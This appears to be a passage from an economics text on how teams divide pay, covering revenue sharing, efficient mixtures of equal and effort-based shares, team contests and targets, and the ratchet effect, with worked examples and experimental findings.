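Partners have no employer to insure them, and they seem to use revenue sharing as insurance. Gaynor and Gertler (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships*, studied medical group practices and found that risk aversion led to more revenue sharing, which significantly reduced physicians' effort. Lang and Gordon (1995), in *Partnerships as Insurance Devices*, treat a partnership as a way for partners to insure each other against bad luck in their careers. Their model predicts that partners in larger firms keep a smaller share of the revenue they bring in, and data from a sample of law firms confirmed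 this.

These findings suggest that Vacus and Korman's effect is hard to avoid. People want insurance because extra money is worth less to them when they already have plenty, and satiation is a strong form of this decline in value. Other things being equal, the partners who most want to share income are therefore also the most likely to work less when their tools improve.

Paying people for their own output also fails to make their pay independent if that output depends on their colleagues. Petersen (1994), in *Individual, Collective, and Systems Rationality in Work Groups*, points out that free-riding can then occur even under individual piece rates, because each worker can work less and let the others' efforts raise his or her output. A fitter whose colleague prepares the parts loses pay when the colleague slows down, however heavily pay is weighted toward the fitter's own output. Vacus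 and Korman's proof that payoffs can't fall no longer applies, because a producer's payoff depends on what others do.

### Paying less for each unit

Another remedy is to keep the sharing rule but lower the rate of pay. Vacus and Korman scale pay so that the workers receive everything they make, which satiates them as capacity rises. Suppose Marta and Owen's firm still splits their output equally but, after buying the new tools, pays out only five-sixths of it. Their payoff table is then identical to the one with the old tools. Both work, each receives 10, and each has a payoff of 8 instead of the 7.5 they averaged at the full rate. The pair makes 24 units, and the firm keeps 4.

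Cutting the rate also works in the Company game with a weight of 0.6. If the firm cuts it by just under a fifth when capacity reaches 2.18, workers face the same choices as just before shirking began. Their payoffs are 0.58 instead of 0.55, and their expected output is 2.18 instead of 1.09.

Pay cuts rarely benefit the workers who take them, and this one does only because the workers are satiated. If workers still value extra pay, the cut just transfers money from them to the firm. For example, workers with logarithmic utility and certain output would make the same effort at the full rate and be better off. Most people's well-being seems to keep rising with income, so an employer should want good evidence of satiation before cutting the rate.

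### Dividing a joint product

So far, each worker's output has simply added to the total. The best division of pay changes when workers draw on a limited resource, such as a fixed pool of customers, so that each extra hour of work brings in less than the one before.

Suppose Marta and Owen's design studio works in a small town. Extra money is again worth its face value to them, and effort of *e* costs *e*²/2. If their total effort is *L*, revenue is 20*L* − *L*², for *L* up to 10. They can see how hard each works, so they can divide revenue equally, in proportion to effort, or by some mixture of the two.

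| How they divide revenue | Effort each | Revenue | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.33 | 88.9 | 38.9 |
| One-third by effort, two-thirds equally | 4 | 96 | 40 |
| Entirely by effort | 5 | 100 | 37.5 |

Equal shares produce too little effort because each partner receives only half of what extra work brings in. Dividing revenue by effort brings in the most revenue but leaves the partners worst off, because they work too much. When both make an effort of 5, a little more work adds no revenue, since the town has no more customers to win, but it gives the partner who does it a larger share of the existing revenue at the other's expense. Each therefore keeps working until the next unit of effort costs 5, although it earns the studio nothing.

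Amartya Sen proved in 1966 that the right mixture of the two rules is efficient when all the members are identical, as Beviá and Corchón (2007), in *Cooperative Production and Efficiency*, note. To find the mixture, let *X*(*L*) be the revenue of *n* partners, λ the fraction they divide by effort, and *X*′ what a little more effort adds to revenue. When everyone works equally hard, a partner who does a little more gains

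*X*′/*n* + λ(1 − 1/*n*)*X*/*L*.

The first term is an equal share of the added revenue. The second is what the partner gains by claiming a larger share of the total. Effort is efficient if this gain equals *X*′, the whole of what the extra effort adds, which requires

λ = *X*′*L*/*X*.

The fraction to divide according to effort, λ, is therefore the ratio of what another unit of effort adds to what the average unit brings in. In the studio, with a total effort of 8, these amounts are 4 and 12, so λ is one-third. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the team.

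When returns don't diminish, the two amounts are equal and λ is one. This is why paying people entirely for their own work causes no excess effort in the Company game, where each worker's product is separate.

How quickly returns diminish determines whether the mixture has to change as capacity rises. If the studio's tools improve so that any amount of effort brings in 50% more revenue, each partner's efficient effort rises from 4 to about 4.3. The partners are closer to exhausting the town's demand, so the fraction they should divide by effort drops from one-third to a quarter. But if a 1% increase in effort always raises revenue by the same percentage, λ equals that percentage at every capacity, so the partners never need to revise their agreement.

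Moene shows in *Lecture notes on economic institutions compared* that the efficient mixture of equal shares and shares by effort is the same however much members care about each other. Partners who care about each other work harder under equal shares, because their effort benefits the others, and hold back under shares by effort, because it harms the others. Under the efficient mixture, a little more effort by Marta leaves Owen's pay unchanged, so her concern for him gives her no reason to work more or less. This is true only of small changes in effort. If Marta stopped working, Owen's pay would fall from 48 to about 43.

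Sen's result depends heavily on the members being identical. Beviá and Corchón looked for rules that are efficient whatever the members' tastes. If returns diminish, no such rule exists for two partners. For larger teams, a rule fails if it bases each member's pay only on that member's effort and the team's total effort.

One pay rule that can work for some production functions raises each member's pay by exactly what their extra effort adds to revenue. Suppose the three partners in the small-town studio make efforts of 3, 2 and 1, and the total of 6 brings in 84. This rule gives them 37, 26 and 21, whereas equal shares would give them 28 each and shares proportional to effort would give them 42, 28 and 14. The rule pays out all the revenue without contradicting Holmström's theorem, because it uses each partner's effort, which Holmström's partners couldn't observe. But most teams couldn't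 easily explain the formula to a new recruit. The member who made an effort of 3 gets the revenue from a total effort of 6, minus twice the revenue from a total of 3, plus the revenues from totals of 2 and 1.

### Prizes for teams and help for colleagues

The same mixture appears in research on groups that compete for a prize, such as sales teams competing for a bonus. Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, examined how free-riding within such groups affects the resources they put into winning. The winning group divides part of the prize equally and the rest according to effort, and the effort-based part gives members a reason not to leave the work to each other.

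When groups choose how much of a prize to divide by effort and how much to divide equally, the strongest incentives aren't always best for their members. In *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2010), when two groups are the same size, the one more likely to win divides its prize more equally. In the simplest case, where the prize is money and members value it at face value, the fraction a group divides by effort equals its chance of losing. A group with a 70% chance of winning divides 30% of its prize by effort, while its rival divides 70%. The weaker group needs the stronger incentive to make up for its disadvantage.

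A contest between teams can prevent rising capacity from leading workers to shirk. If a team's chance of winning depends on its share of all the teams' output, doubling everyone's capacity leaves every team's chances unchanged. The prize hasn't grown either, so nobody is any closer to satiation, and people make the same effort as before. Output doubles, but workers gain nothing unless the employer also raises the prize.

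Adding an individual prize to a team prize can also help keep effort up. In *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, Majerczyk, Sheremeta and Tian (2019) had 144 students compete in teams of three. In each round, students received 60 points and could put any number of them towards winning two 180-point prizes, one for the team and one for an individual. Teammates could talk before deciding.

| What effort could win | Predicted effort if selfish | Predicted effort if the team acts as one | Actual average effort |
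|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| A larger share within the team | 20 | 0 | 25.1 |
| Victory over the other team | 10 | 30 | 42.6 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 47.2 |

Students' effort declined over time when they competed only against the other team, but not when they also competed within their own team. The difference in average effort between the two conditions was small, however, and was significant only when Majerczyk and colleagues compared the same people's behavior in both. Students also earned the least when they put in the most effort, because the prizes were fixed and effort used up points they could have kept.

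Those students could help a teammate only by contributing points. At work, time spent on one's own tasks is often time not spent helping others. *Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives* (Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2011) tested pay under this tradeoff, using 76 teams of four students who defended an area on a simulated radar screen. One member had half the team's workload, so the other three needed to help. Under group pay, everyone on the better of two teams received $10. Under mixed pay, each member of the better team received $5, and another $5 went to anyone who outscored the person in the same seat on the other team.

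Mixed pay made people faster, but they also shot at more of the wrong targets. The amount of their own work they did rose by about 5% of the average, while helping fell by about a quarter of the average. Teams with mixed pay performed worse overall, although Barnes and colleagues caution that speed could matter more than accuracy or helping in other kinds of work. The experiment included no teams with purely individual pay, so it can't show whether those teams would have done even worse.

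An employer who raises the own-output weight to prevent shirking should therefore expect people to help each other less. The Company game doesn't include this drawback because its workers can't help each other.

### Team targets

Holmström's remedy of paying everyone if the team reaches a target, and nobody if it doesn't, can also motivate satiated workers. Under the new tools, Marta and Owen could each receive 12 if they made 24 units together and nothing otherwise. If one works, the other will too, because shirking would cut their pay from 12 to nothing rather than to 9. As in the studio, though, it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk, and Fleckinger and colleagues note that collective pay often has this problem.

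Petersen found that targets of this kind covered about half of American workers on group incentives, and that they were more common for groups than for individuals. Builders often work under a similar rule, with a penalty for missing a deadline. Petersen uses data from two American industries to argue that targets can solve the free-rider problem, but adds that nobody knows whether construction firms adopted them for this reason.

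A fixed output target wastes gains in capacity. For example, suppose two workers each choose any amount of effort *e* at a cost of *e*²/2. Their output is γ times their total effort, and each receives 1 if output reaches 2.

With a capacity of 1, the target requires a total effort of 2. Doing it all would cost one person 2, which is more than the payment of 1, so both have to work. If they split the effort equally, each has a payoff of ½.

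With a capacity of 2, a total effort of 1 is enough. If they divide it equally, each one's payoff rises to 0.875, but output stays at 2, since nobody earns anything by going further. One person can also now do everything at a cost of ½. If the other does nothing, this is still worth a payment of 1, so there is a new equilibrium in which one worker has a payoff of ½ and the other free-rides for 1. (The improvement does have one advantage. With the old capacity, both doing nothing was an equilibrium, and now it isn't.)

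The employer could double the target to 4, which restores the old effort levels and doubles output. But if the payment stays at 1, both workers are back to a payoff of ½, and the employer takes the entire gain. A target of 4 is also too low to be efficient. More effort is worthwhile when effort is more productive, and the efficient output of this pair is 2γ², or 8 at a capacity of 2. Each worker would bear an effort cost of 2 to reach it, so a payment of 1 wouldn't be enough. If the workers received everything they made, each would get 4 for reaching a target of 8 and have a payoff of 2. Both the target and the payment therefore have to rise fourfold when capacity doubles. As in Holmström's remedy, someone outside the team also has to keep the output if the pair falls short.

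Luck makes targets harder to use. If two workers each fail half the time despite making an effort, a target that requires both to succeed goes unmet three-quarters of the time, so the payment for meeting it has to be large enough to make up for the misses.

### When workers hide what they can do

The main objection to raising targets is that workers will anticipate the increase. If a good year leads to a harder target, they have a reason to produce less. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

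Suppose the two workers' capacity has doubled to 2, but the employer doesn't know it. Their target is still 2, which gives each a payoff of 0.875. The employer now offers each of them a bonus of 0.5 if they make 4 this year. Each would have to put in extra effort worth 0.375, so each would come out 0.125 ahead. But the employer would then know what they can do. If 4 becomes the target next year, for the usual payment of 1, each worker's payoff will fall to 0.5. Each would lose three times as much in that year as they gained from the bonus, and would go on losing in later years, so they do better to keep making 2.

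Cutting the rate per unit has the same drawback. Once they had the new tools, Marta and Owen would prefer five-sixths of the rate to the full rate, but satiated workers like them are unusual. Others would learn to conceal any improvement that might lead to a cut.

An employer often doesn't need to infer workers' capacity from their output. A firm that buys its workers better tools can test what those tools can do. But workers can more easily hide an improvement that comes from their own experience or ingenuity.

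When capacity is hidden, the employer can raise the payment along with the target. If each worker receives 1.375 for reaching 4, each has a payoff of 0.875, the same as when they were concealing their ability. The employer pays 0.75 more in total and gets 2 more units of output. A slightly larger payment could leave everyone better off, but the workers have to trust the employer to keep paying it after they have shown what they can do.

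Promising to keep the terms fixed for several years makes this easier to believe and lets workers profit from an improvement before the target rises. In the example, three years of the bonus would make up for one year at the harder target. But if capacity is rising quickly, the target will be out of date much of the time.

An employer with several similar teams can instead base each team's target on what the others produce. A team that does well then raises its rivals' targets but not its own. Fleckinger and colleagues recommend this kind of relative pay when the same factors affect everyone's results, as a new tool would. They also warn that it invites workers to collude. Comparing the teams would not show that they were all holding back together.

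Competition for workers also limits what an employer can take. Fleckinger and colleagues observe that if workers can leave with their clients or sell their output themselves, the firm has to pay them at least what they would earn by doing so. A salesperson who has become more skilled therefore has more protection than a machine operator whose machine has been improved.

### Different causes, different remedies

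People who are satiated should be able to do a little less, rather than having to choose between full effort and none. Suppose Marta and Owen can make a partial effort with the new tools, and that half the effort brings half the cost and half the extra output. If they still split their output equally, they can each make two-thirds of a full effort, produce 10 units and receive 10. Neither would gain by doing more, because pay above 10 is worth nothing to them, and doing less would reduce their pay by more than it saved in effort costs. Output is 20, as it was with the old tools, and each has a payoff of about 8.67 instead of 8. An employer who wants more than 20 units has to pay less per unit or set a target.

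If the problem is mainly that workers ignore how their shirking hurts colleagues, basing pay more on each worker's own output addresses it directly. This suits work that people do separately, where luck plays a small part or the employer can insure them against it with a steady wage. Collective pay is better when team members need each other's help. Fleckinger and colleagues find that it also has an advantage when members can see each other's effort and expect to keep working together.

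When tasks are complementary and workers can see each other's effort, an employer should be careful about whose reward it changes. In the example of Winter's incentive reversal, Marta stopped working when the cost of effort fell, because Owen would then build the product whether or not she had worked. The employer can reverse this by cutting Owen's reward from 2.4 to 2.3. Working alone is then worth 0.92 to him, just less than its new cost of 0.93, so he again works only if Marta has. She goes back to work, and the chance of success returns to 0.9. Owen's payoff rises from 0.03 to 1.14 despite his smaller reward.

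The margin is thin, and Owen would again work alone if effort became even slightly easier for him. Raising Marta's reward above 1.86 is safer, because she then gains by working whenever Owen works, even without the threat that he will stop.
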